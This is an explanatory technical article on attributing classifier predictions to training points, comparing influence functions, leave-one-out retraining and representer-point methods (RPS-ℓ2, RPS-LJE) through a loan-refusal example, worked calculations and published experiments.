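# Explaining deep classifiers and ensembles by their training points: what such explanations can and cannot reveal

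## What does it mean to explain a prediction by training points?

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes. Most classifiers now learn from examples, which are past cases labelled with the right answer. A training-point explanation scores each example by how far it supports or opposes one particular prediction. The idea is older than modern neural networks. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians worked out how to find, without refitting the line each time, which single measurement had distorted a regression line. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied one of these tools to modern machine learning, and many other methods have followed. *Traceprop* (2026) lists debugging, data valuation, copyright and privacy analysis, and machine unlearning (making a model forget particular examples) among the current uses.

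Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a loan applicant, and she asks which past cases led to the refusal. The bank trained the classifier on 10,000 earlier loans, each with a description of the borrower and a label for whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so their cases have no label. For this reason, the loan example in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) draws its training data only from approved loans. An explanation by training points can include only cases in the training set, so the applicant will learn about borrowers who received loans, some of whom defaulted, but not about other people the bank refused.

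A more familiar kind of explanation scores the features of the input. It might show that the applicant's debts counted against her and her income counted in her favour. Feature scores take the trained model as given, whereas scores for training points concern how the training data shaped the model.

### Terms

The training set consists of n past loans, written as pairs zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ describes a borrower and yᵢ is the label. A neural network has adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as w. The loss L(z, w) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on example z. For classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so the loss is large for a confident mistake and near zero for a confident correct answer. Training software tries to make the average loss over the training set small by changing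 the parameters in many small steps against the gradient. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly.

All the layers of a network before the last turn the input x into a vector φ(x), the embedding. The last layer is linear. It multiplies the entries of the embedding by weights θ, which are part of w, and adds up the products. The result is a logit, a class score not yet converted into a probability. Suppose the applicant's embedding is (0.2, 1.0, 0.5) and the weights for "will default" are (1, 2, −1). The logit is then 0.2 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.7. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, turns this logit into a default probability of about 0.85, so the bank refuses the application.

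### Three kinds of ensemble

The bank may use boosted trees instead of a single network. Its data are tables, and Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, describe boosted trees as generally stronger than deep learning on tabular data. Boosted trees are an ensemble, a model that sums or averages the outputs of several models, in this case decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests ("are debts above half of income?") until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the value the tree outputs.

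A random forest grows its trees independently, each on a bootstrap sample, which is n random draws with replacement from the n training examples. The forest then combines the trees' predictions. According to *Ensembles*, a chapter in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, the library averages the trees' probabilities, whereas the original method let each tree vote for a class. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct training examples, so any one past loan is missing, on average, from the samples of more than a third of the trees.

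Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, set out in general form, adds trees in sequence. It starts from a constant f₀. In each round it works out, for every training example, how the loss would change if the current output moved up or down, and fits a small tree to the direction that lowers the loss. After T rounds the output is

f(x) = f₀ + m₁(x) + … + m_T(x),

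where mₜ is the tree from round t, and for a two-class problem the sigmoid turns this sum into a probability. The order matters for anyone tracing a prediction back to data, because a loan that alters an early tree also alters the errors that all later trees have to correct.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained the networks separately, averaged their probabilities, and recommended using five. The networks differ because each starts from different random parameters and trains on the data in a different order. The researchers also tried training each network on a bootstrap sample but found that this made performance worse, so every network in the standard recipe trains on every example.

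### Resemblance, share and removal

"Which past cases led to this refusal?" is ambiguous, and people who work on these methods do not always keep its meanings apart. It can stand for any of three questions:

- Which training points resemble this input, as the model represents it?
- Into which shares, one per training point, can the output be divided?
- What would change if a given point were not in the training set?

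Resemblance is the easiest to compute. The bank takes the applicant's embedding and finds the past loans with the closest embeddings. The language-model system in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) works roughly this way. It retrieves the pieces of training text most similar to an output, because estimating the effect of removal was intractable at that scale. The paper presents the result as a proxy for influence, not as a causal account. This caution is right, because two files can have similar embeddings even if neither did much to shape the model.

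Some explanations, such as representer values, divide the logit into n shares that add up to it, one for each past loan. Each share depends on the loan's weight and on how similar its embedding is to the applicant's. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) contrasts this approach with methods that imitate retraining, and leaves the exact relationship between the two open.

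The answers can differ widely for the same loan. Suppose a clerical error has put one defaulted loan into the bank's records three times. The three copies resemble the applicant equally and receive equal shares of the logit, but deleting one may barely change the prediction because two remain. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

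Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that some training images of a 7 hurt its prediction on a test image of a 7. In a second experiment, they classified photographs of dogs and fish with a large pre-trained network, retraining only its last layer. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were pictures of dogs. A list of nearest neighbours would have missed them. Similarly, a loan that somebody repaid in full can push a bank's model towards refusing another applicant.

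### The leave-one-out effect

Removal has an exact definition. Let ŵ be the parameters after training on all n examples, and ŵ₋ᵢ the parameters after training again without zᵢ. The leave-one-out effect of zᵢ on a test case z_test is

L(z_test, ŵ₋ᵢ) − L(z_test, ŵ).

For the applicant, z_test combines her description with the label "will default", the prediction she wants explained. The definition does not need her true label, which nobody knows. A past loan supported the refusal, and is called a proponent, if removing it from the training data raises the loss on "will default"; it is an opponent if removing it lowers that loss. The loss is the usual choice of quantity, but *Under the Influence* (2026) states the same definition for any differentiable function of the parameters, so a logit would also work.

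Computing the effect of every loan takes one training run per loan plus the original run, or 10,001 runs for the bank. *Concept Influence* (2026) says this approach requires too much computation to be practical even for small models. Two networks that start from different random parameters can also disagree about the same applicant, even when their training data are identical, and that disagreement can hide the effect of one loan. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that estimating a single example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ requires a number of trained models proportional to 1/σ², so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

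### The influence function

Koh and Liang estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, and removing it reduces that weight to zero. They use calculus to find the rate at which the best parameters shift when the weight changes by a very small ε. Multiplying this rate by −1/n, the change in weight that corresponds to full removal, gives an estimate of how far the parameters would shift if the example were removed.

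The formula follows from a balance of forces. At the end of training the gradients of all the examples cancel, because otherwise some further step would still lower the average loss. Taking out zᵢ upsets the balance by (1/n)∇L(zᵢ, ŵ), where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. How far the parameters must move to restore it depends on how sharply the average loss curves around ŵ. The Hessian H records this curvature. It is a square table of second derivatives, and each entry gives how fast the slope along one parameter changes as another parameter moves. Its inverse H⁻¹ converts an imbalance in slope into the movement that cancels it, so the parameters shift by approximately

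ŵ₋ᵢ − ŵ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, ŵ).

Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss then gives the estimated leave-one-out effect:

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, ŵ).

From right to left, the terms in the product measure how strongly the past loan pulls on the parameters, how easily the parameters move, and how much their movement changes the applicant's prediction. Koh and Liang describe the middle term as the resistance of the other training points. When many other loans constrain the parameters, the loss curves steeply and removing one loan moves the parameters only a little, whereas the same pull would move them far if few loans constrained them.

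We can check the arithmetic on a model with one parameter. Suppose the bank assigns every borrower the same repayment rate w, and the loss is half the squared error. Borrowers repaid 90 of 100 past loans, so ŵ = 0.90. The Hessian is 1. A defaulted loan counts as 0, so its gradient is 0.90 − 0 = 0.90, and the formula predicts that removing it raises the rate by 0.0090. The true new rate is 90/99, a rise of 0.0091. For a repaid loan, the predicted and true falls are both 0.0010 to four decimal places.

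The sign convention varies between papers. Koh and Liang's score has a minus sign because it describes the effect of giving a training example more weight, so a positive value marks a harmful example. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) reverses the sign so that a positive value marks a helpful example, as in the formula above.

A large network's Hessian is too big to write down, let alone invert. With n training points and p parameters, the direct calculation takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. Koh and Liang approximate the product H⁻¹∇L(z_test, ŵ) once per test case by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. Scoring each past loan then takes one gradient and one dot product.

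The derivation assumes that training has converged, so that ŵ is the minimum at which the gradients cancel. It also assumes that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which guarantees that H has an inverse. Logistic regression with ℓ2 regularisation, a penalty of strength λ on the squared size of the weights, meets these conditions. So does the last layer of a classifier with frozen embeddings and the same penalty, since training it amounts to logistic regression on φ(x). Koh and Liang compared the estimates with actual retraining for a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, and the two matched closely.

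Whole networks break both assumptions, because engineers often stop training early and the loss surface has many low points. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows that influence functions do not need a convex loss, only a strict local minimum. But the formula then predicts how that one minimum shifts, and a fresh training run may end up elsewhere. Koh and Liang tested the method on a network of 2,616 parameters, adding a small constant to the curvature to make the Hessian invertible. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, but they retrained the network from its existing parameters, so the test does not show how well the method predicts retraining from scratch. The record is poorer on larger networks. *IMU* (2025), a paper on machine unlearning, reports that experiments by Basu and colleagues found the estimates frequently wrong about retraining,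 and that later work has defended their use.

### Why "post-hoc" matters

Post-hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) contrasts them with intrinsic methods, which depend on a model designed to be interpretable. The paper notes that post-hoc methods suit banking, where quality is assessed after a model exists, and legal proceedings, which may require an explanation long after the decision. It also reports the standing criticism that such methods can give false explanations of models that were not designed to be explained.

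An auditor who takes up the applicant's complaint is in this position. The auditor did not choose the bank's architecture, loss or training schedule, and may be unable to retrain the model because the budget, the code or the original random seeds are missing. In that case the leave-one-out effect is still well defined, but the auditor can only estimate it. The auditor also cannot use methods that must run during training. *Traceprop*, for example, saves compressed gradients while the model trains, which avoids the one or two extra passes over the training set that comparable post-hoc methods require. The auditor has to make those passes, which requires the bank's 10,000 loan files as well as the model's parameters.

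## How can a network's output be divided among its training points?

An auditor who has the bank's network and loan files can divide the applicant's logit into representer values, one share per past loan, by refitting only the last layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derived these values and named them after representer theorems, which show that the solution of a penalised learning problem can be written as a sum over the training data. Their method, RPS-ℓ2, requires an ℓ2 penalty on the last-layer weights.

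### From a penalty to a sum

Suppose the bank trains its network to minimise

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, w) + λ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared last-layer weights. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, including the part of it that concerns θ. A training example affects θ only through its own logit, θᵀφ(xᵢ). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to θ is therefore a single number, ∂L/∂logitᵢ, times its embedding φ(xᵢ). Adding the gradient of the penalty and setting the total to zero gives

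(1/n) Σ (∂L/∂logitᵢ) φ(xᵢ) + 2λθ = 0.

Solving for θ gives

θ = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂L/∂logitᵢ.

So the last-layer weights are a weighted sum of the training embeddings. Multiplying by the embedding of a new input x turns this into a sum for its logit:

θᵀφ(x) = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(x).

Each term is one training point's representer value. The weight αᵢ is the same for every test input, while the dot product φ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(x) measures how similar the two embeddings are. With more than two classes, each class has its own logit, and each training point has one α per class.

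The theorem holds for any number of layers below the last one, and the stationary point need not be the best possible solution. If the last layer has a bias (an added constant) that the penalty does not cover, the bias stays outside the sum as a remainder. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) avoids this remainder by appending a 1 to every embedding, which makes the bias one more weight.

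For the bank's two-class loss, ∂L/∂logit is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of default and y is 1 if the loan defaulted and 0 if it was repaid. With λ = 0.001, 2λn is 20. Using the earlier weights (1, 2, −1), the model gives a past borrower with embedding (0.4, 1.0, 0.2) a default probability of 0.90. The dot product of this borrower's embedding and the applicant's is 1.18. If the borrower defaulted, α is (1 − 0.90)/20 = 0.005 and the loan adds about 0.006 to the applicant's logit. If the borrower repaid, α is −0.045 and the loan subtracts about 0.053.

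Yeh and colleagues call points with positive values excitatory and those with negative values inhibitory. Here the repaid loan weighs nine times as much as the defaulted one would, because the model gave the wrong outcome a high probability. Since such errors produce large weights, the weights are also useful for finding wrong labels.

### Three points worked by hand

A one-weight model shows what a share does and does not measure. Let the loss be ½(θφ − y)² and set 2λn = 1. Point A has embedding 1 and label 1. Points B and C both have embedding 2 but have opposite labels, 1 and −1 respectively. The stationary condition gives θ = (1 + 2 − 2)/(1 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 0.1, so a test input with embedding 1 gets an output of 0.1. Each α is y − θφ, the label minus the model's output.

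| Point | Share, 2λn = 1 | Share, 2λn = 0.1 | Estimated change if removed, 2λn = 1 | Actual change if removed, 2λn = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 8.9 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| B | 1.6 | 15.6 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| C | −2.4 | −24.4 | +0.24 | +0.40 |

The shares at 2λn = 1 add up to the output, 0.1. Removing C and refitting on A and B with the same penalty gives θ = 3/6, which raises the output to 0.5. This rise of 0.4 is much smaller than the 2.4 we would get by subtracting C's share alone, because the other shares also change. A and B had large shares because C moved the weight away from values that fit their labels better. After the refit, A's share falls to 0.5 and B's to zero.

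The influence function predicts a rise of 0.24, which is too small but much closer than the share of 2.4. It divides C's pull by the full curvature of 10, where 9 comes from the data and 1 from the penalty. A share divides the same pull by the penalty's part alone. The two scores differ by a constant factor when there is a single weight, so they rank the points identically, but with many weights the data's curvature varies by direction and the rankings can differ.

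Weakening the penalty to 2λn = 0.1 makes every share about ten times larger but moves the output only from 0.10 to 0.11. Removing C would now raise the output by 0.48, close to the earlier 0.40. Two banks could therefore report shares that differ by a factor of ten even though their models give nearly the same output for every applicant and change by similar amounts when a loan is deleted.

Even for one fixed model, the division is not unique. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses a different exact split for ridge regression, which is linear regression with an ℓ2 penalty. It writes the prediction as a sum of the training labels, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the embeddings. For A, B and C this gives shares of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, which also add up to 0.1, and weakening the penalty barely changes them. But a point labelled 0 always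 gets a share of zero, so the result depends on how the labels were coded. The split also relies on the squared loss, under which the prediction is linear in the labels.

Even if each share must equal a weight α times a similarity, the division is not unique. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, point out that some changes to the weights leave the output unchanged for every input. For example, lowering A's weight by 2 and raising B's by 1 keeps θ at 0.1, but the shares become −1.1, 3.6 and −2.4, so A changes from a supporter to an opponent. Such alternatives exist whenever there are more training points than entries in the embedding, as with 10,000 loans and an embedding of a few hundred numbers. Tsai and colleagues prefer the weights that come from the loss gradient because these reflect how sensitive the loss is at each point. This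 is a sensible convention, but the prediction does not require it.

### A network that is already trained

The bank's engineers may have used no penalty, or stopped training before the last layer converged. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that final layers rarely reach a stationary point in ordinary training. Retraining the whole network with a penalty could produce a model that behaves differently, so its shares would explain the wrong model. Yeh and colleagues therefore freeze the embeddings and refit only θ. They replace the true labels with the original network's class probabilities for each training input, and minimise the mismatch plus λ‖θ‖². This problem is convex, so software can solve it precisely. A small λ keeps the refitted layer close to the original but can make convergence slow.

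The refit changes what the shares mean, because the formula no longer includes the true labels. Suppose an auditor refits the three-point model to its own outputs, which are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With 2λn = 1, the new weight is 0.09 and the shares are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. Point C, whose label of −1 pulled the original model down, now counts as a supporter. Labels still matter to the extent that the network learned from them, but a label it failed to learn has little effect on the shares. In their experiment on finding wrong labels, Yeh and colleagues trained the penalised model on the actual labels instead.

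They checked the decomposition on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a standard image network called VGG-16. With λ = 0.001, the probabilities computed from the sum of shares had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's output on both training and test images. Both sets of values appear to come from the refitted network, for which the theorem guarantees that they are equal at a stationary point. If so, the result confirms that the optimiser reached a stationary point, but it does not measure how closely the refitted network follows the original.

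The computation is fast. On CIFAR-10, the refit took about 7 seconds, and scoring all training points for one test image then took 0.10 seconds on average, compared with 267 seconds for the influence function. On a set of animal photographs, the refit took 12 seconds, and scoring took 0.19 seconds, compared with 173. Once the weights α are known, a new test image requires only one dot product per training image, whereas the influence function as then implemented needed a new curvature calculation for each test image.

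Yeh and colleagues also found that the influence function gave exactly zero for every training point on more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they count as a numerical failure. But the influence function measures changes in the loss, which is nearly flat when a prediction is very confident, so a value near zero may be roughly right about the effect of removing a training point. Scores that are all zero still don't help someone who wants a list of examples.

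### The antelopes mistaken for deer

The animal photographs come from the Animals with Attributes dataset, which gives each image one label. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a network on it to over 90% accuracy. The network misclassified 15 of the 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory points for the class "antelope". All four showed antelopes but were labeled as another animal, such as zebra or elephant.

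Yeh and colleagues infer that the network learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside a larger animal. They suggest cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image. The network also made the same mistake on one of the four training images, predicting deer. It misclassified 8 of the 863 training images of antelopes, 6 of them as deer.

This is a good lead for someone debugging a dataset, since four photographs out of thousands exposed a real flaw in the labelling. More evidence is needed to show that those photographs caused the 12 errors. The paper reports no retraining with the four images removed or relabelled, and the three-point example shows that a training point can have a large negative share but a much smaller removal effect. The paper also doesn't report whether the same four images inhibit the 166 antelopes that the network classified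 correctly. If they do, they cannot by themselves explain the errors. This is plausible because representer explanations are often nearly identical within a class.

### Beyond the last layer

RPS-ℓ2 treats the embeddings as fixed, although every training image helped to shape them. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that it can miss influence that is clear in other layers. If training on a loan led the bank's network to treat frequent changes of address as a warning sign, the change may have been mostly in the early layers, and the loan's share of the logit would not reflect it.

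Tsai and colleagues also score a training point by a weight times a similarity, but they allow the similarity to be any kernel, a function that behaves like a dot product between vectors. Their generalised representer score is αᵢ K(xᵢ, x), where αᵢ is the weight and K is the kernel. They prove that only scores of this form satisfy five conditions. One is that a training point with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other. Another is that multiplying the scores from each point to the next around a loop of training points gives the same result in both directions. This loop condition forces a score to split into a weight and a symmetric similarity. The condition is mathematically appealing, but the real effects of retraining a network need not satisfy it.

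The theorem allows different choices of kernel and weights. One option is the tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its parameters, so it reflects every layer. The influence function also belongs to this family, and its kernel places the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. To get the weights, one can fit a kernel model to the network's outputs, as RPS-ℓ2 does, take the loss gradients of the trained network, or sum each example's loss gradients over training, which Tsai and colleagues call tracking.

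They compared the choices on two image and two text datasets, each cut down to two classes of about 6,000 examples. For each test input, they deleted up to 10% of the training set, starting with the examples a method scored as most harmful to the prediction, and retrained. If the method is good, deleting these examples should raise the prediction score a lot.

| Average rise after deletion | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Toxicity (comments) | AGnews (news) |
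|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS-ℓ2 | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer kernel, tracked weights | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Tangent kernel, tracked weights | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Influence function (last layer only for text) | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |

RPS-ℓ2 performs poorly partly because it looks only at the last layer. The tangent kernel does better with the same weights. But replacing the weights while keeping the last-layer kernel also helps on all four datasets. Tsai and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the loss has flattened and its gradients carry little information. The refit also discards the true labels, which may contribute. An auditor who arrives after training can use tracked weights only if the bank recorded them.

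Other researchers have used tangent kernels to build substitutes for the whole network. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) conclude that kernel machines with approximate tangent kernels imitate networks well. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) use tangent-kernel features to score a group of training examples by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without them. Their score favours varied groups, which helps keep near-copies of one loan from filling the list.

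The division can even be exact across all layers. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) showed this for networks trained by gradient descent, and *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to AdamW, a widely used training algorithm. At each step, the change in the output equals the movement of the parameters times the average gradient of the output along that movement, and the training examples each contribute to the movement. Adding up an example's contributions over all steps gives its share of the output. The output of the untrained network and the effect of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, belong to no example.

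With 100 points to approximate each average, the sum reproduced every classification decision of three small networks. Eichin and colleagues also tested whether the shares predict the results of retraining on other subsets of the data. The shares did only about as well as TracIn, a simpler method that compares gradients at saved checkpoints, and no method in the test did well. Although the shares cover every layer and every training step exactly, they do not measure how removing a training point would change the output.

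### Where shares and removal come together

Yolcu and colleagues change the loss so that the list of contributing training points can be short. They replace the last layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero for any example whose correct class leads the others by a margin of at least 1. Those examples get α = 0 and contribute nothing. RPS-ℓ2 typically gives every training point a non-zero share, so with 10,000 loans the ten largest shares may account for little of the logit.

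They also prove that an example's share equals its influence unless the example lies exactly on the margin. Influence here means the rate at which the output changes as the example's weight in the loss falls. In the three-point model, the shares were ten times too large because they ignored the curvature that came from the data. The support vector machine's loss consists of straight pieces, so away from the joins the data add no curvature and all of it comes from the penalty.

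The exception is substantial because the theorem does not cover examples on the margin, and these include every example with an intermediate weight. All other examples have either no weight or the maximum weight. Removing an example entirely can also push others across the margin, which a rate of change does not capture. Even so, on animal photographs the method came third of nine on the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method's scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data.

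Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, compared the shares assigned to training images with the effect of removing those images. They took a network trained to recognise individual gorillas, fitted a linear classifier for sex to its internal activations, and divided that classifier among its training images. Blackbacks, maturing males that are hard to tell from adult females, were four times as common among the main contributors as in the training set. The researchers then removed each gorilla's images in turn and refitted the classifier. No removal changed its accuracy on new gorillas by more than 0.016, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gorillas with the largest shares also tended to have the largest effects when removed, but removing some of them improved the classifier.

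A share of one prediction and a change in overall accuracy are different quantities, so some disagreement was to be expected. The study's test of the penalty is closer to the three-point example. Varying the penalty's strength changed accuracy by only 0.008 on average in the later layers but changed which images made up the classifier.

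## Why did inputs of one class get nearly the same explanation, and what did the repair change?

Before the gorilla study, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) reported in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* that RPS-ℓ2 explanations can change with the strength of the penalty. They also reported that RPS-ℓ2 gives almost the same list of training examples for all the inputs a network puts in one class. Their replacement, RPS-LJE, drops the penalty and divides up the logit of the original network.

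### Four cars with one explanation

Sui and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet, a common type of image network, to tell horses from cars in CIFAR-10. For one test image of a car, they listed the three training images with the largest shares at each of four penalty strengths between 0.00001 and 0.1. The list at the weakest penalty had no images in common with the other three. Yet across this range the sum of the shares correlated with the prediction at about 0.999, so checking the sum could not show which list to trust.

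They then fixed λ and explained four test images of cars. All four got the same three training images in the same order. Changing λ put a different image in first place, but it was still the same image for all four cars. A bank that used the method might explain every refusal with the same few past loans.

A shared list may be correct. If one mislabelled car makes the network less likely to answer "car", it may be among the most influential images for every car. Testing this would require deleting the shared images, retraining, and checking whether the predictions for all four cars changed by similar amounts, which Sui and colleagues did not do. The dependence on λ is harder to defend, because λ is part of the explanation, and changing it does not change the network being explained.

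### How the weights swamp the similarities

A training point's share is αᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(x), and the input x affects it only through φ(x). Suppose the bank's model gives one past defaulter a default probability of 0.90 and another a probability of 0.999. With 2λn = 20, their weights αᵢ are 0.005 and 0.00005. The better-fitted loan would rank higher in an applicant's list only if its dot product with her embedding were more than a hundred times as large, and embeddings within a class rarely differ that much.

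Much smaller differences in weight can also determine the ranking. Suppose every car has the embedding (10, 1) or (10, −1), where the 10 marks it as a car and the other entry gives its body shape. The dot product of two cars is 101 if they have the same shape and 99 if they don't. A training car whose weight is 3% larger than another's will therefore rank above it for every test car, whatever the cars' shapes.

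Sui and colleagues identified this effect by plotting each training image's rank against αᵢφ(xᵢ), the part of the share that does not involve the test image. The rank correlated strongly with this part, which they call the dominant term.

The last layer makes the problem worse because it comes after the network has discarded much of what distinguishes one input from another. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) measured the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of different news stories in a small network that sorts them by topic. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last.

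The list also changes with λ because of the weights. When RPS-ℓ2 refits the last layer to copy the original network, αᵢ is proportional to the gap between the two networks' outputs on training point i. Changing the penalty λ changes which training points have the largest gaps, and these points move to the top of every input's list.

### A step away and back

Sui and colleagues start from the same fact as the representer theorem: at the end of training, the gradients of the examples cancel. They have no penalty term from which to solve for the weights, so they use the curvature of the loss instead. The procedure works on the last layer alone, with the embeddings frozen:

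1. Take the trained weights θ, at which the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Make one step of gradient ascent, which raises the training loss slightly, to reach nearby weights θ*.
3. Approximate the average gradient at θ by its value at θ* plus the curvature H times the distance θ − θ*. H is the Hessian of the average loss, computed at θ*.
4. Set this approximation to zero and solve for θ.

The "Jacobian" in the method's name is the gradient that step 3 expands. The result is

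θ ≈ θ* − (1/n) Σ H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ*).

In words, one curvature-corrected step downhill from θ* leads back to the trained weights, and each training example contributes its own part of that step. To get a sum for the logit, divide the starting point θ* equally among the n examples and multiply by the embedding of the input x. The share of example i is then

θ*ᵀφ(x)/n − (1/n) (∂L/∂logitᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x).

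The calculation needs the model and its training data but no record of the training run. It does not change the network, because it uses θ* only as the point to expand around.

### The three points without a penalty

With no penalty, the three-point model from earlier has θ = (1 + 2 − 2)/(1 + 4 + 4) = 0.111. The average gradient at this θ is zero, so a gradient-ascent step computed from all three points would leave θ unchanged. Sui and colleagues use stochastic ascent, which computes the gradient from a sample of the data. A step on point C alone, with a learning rate (step size) of about 0.036, moves θ to θ* = 0.2.

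At θ* = 0.2, the gradients of A, B and C are −0.8, −1.2 and 2.8, and the Hessian of the average loss is 3. For a test input with embedding 1, each point's share is 0.2/3 minus one ninth of its gradient. The shares are 0.156, 0.200 and −0.244, which add up to the output, 0.111. The table compares these shares with those from two other expansion points.

| Point | Share, θ* = 0.111 (no step) | Share, θ* = 0.2 | Share, θ* = 0.5 | Actual change in output if removed |
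|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.136 | 0.156 | 0.222 | −0.111 |
| B | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.167 | −0.311 |
| C | −0.235 | −0.244 | −0.278 | +0.489 |

The method works even with no step (θ* = θ), and the shares still add up to 0.111. A long step makes the shares misleading. At θ* = 0.5, A's share becomes larger than B's, although removing B changes the output almost three times as much as removing A. The shares still add up to exactly 0.111 because the expansion is exact for a squared loss, so checking the sum can't reveal that θ* is too far from θ.

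### How much differs from the influence function

The term θ*ᵀφ(x)/n is the same for every training point, so it can change their signs but not their ranking. With a logit of 1.7 and 10,000 past loans, every loan receives about 0.00017 before its own gradient is taken into account. A loan that the model fits perfectly, with a gradient of zero, therefore counts as supporting the refusal, and so does a loan that weighs very slightly against it.

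The rest of each share is the influence function for the last layer, computed at θ* for the logit instead of the loss. At θ* = 0.2, subtracting the common 0.067 from the three points' shares leaves 0.089, 0.133 and −0.311. The estimated changes in output when each point is removed are therefore −0.089, −0.133 and +0.311. Computed at the trained weights, the influence function gives −0.099, −0.173 and +0.272.

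Sui and colleagues acknowledge that RPS-LJE resembles the influence function but name two differences. The influence function multiplies every score by a factor that depends on the test point, whereas RPS-LJE adds a term that depends on the test point. The two methods also compute their derivatives at different weights, θ and θ*. For a model with one logit, the factor is a single number for each test point. Neither the factor nor the added term changes the order of the training points, except that the factor may reverse the whole list, depending on whether a positive score means a higher loss or a higher logit. Any other difference in ranking must therefore come from the step from θ to θ*, which must be small for RPS-LJE to work well. With three or more classes, the factor has one entry per class and can mix the logits, so explaining the loss and explaining a single logit can give different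 orders.

Some of this is hard to see in the published formula, which writes each share as a weight αᵢ times the plain dot product φ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(x), with H⁻¹ inside the weight. But H⁻¹ is a matrix that acts on the embedding, and it cannot be moved out from between the two vectors unless the loss curves equally in every direction. For one logit, the natural similarity is φ(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x). To fit the constant term into the same form, the formula also divides θ* by each entry of φ(xᵢ), which fails whenever an entry is zero. DEEL's *Representer Point Selection*, the documentation for an independent implementation in a Python library, lists a small constant that prevents division by zero, presumably for this reason.

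Yeh, who led the work on RPS-ℓ2, Taly and colleagues also describe RPS-LJE as very similar to an influence function for the last layer, arranged to satisfy the representer theorem.

The published examples agree with the algebra. For three test images, Sui and colleagues show the four strongest supporting and four strongest opposing training images under each method. The last-layer influence function and RPS-LJE gave the same image in 22 of 24 cases. On the image network, the two methods' scores for the leading training images of each test image almost always had a correlation above 0.999, but on boosted trees the scores were often unrelated.

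### Why the lists became more individual

Sui and colleagues say the inverse Hessian keeps a few badly predicted points from dominating. The car example suggests how it might help. If both body shapes are equally common and the model is equally sure of every image, the curvature is 100 times as large along the "car" entry as along the shape entry. Dividing each entry's contribution by its curvature turns the similarities of 101 and 99 into 2 and 0, up to a common factor. The difference between the shapes is then large enough that a 3% advantage in weight no longer decides the ranking.

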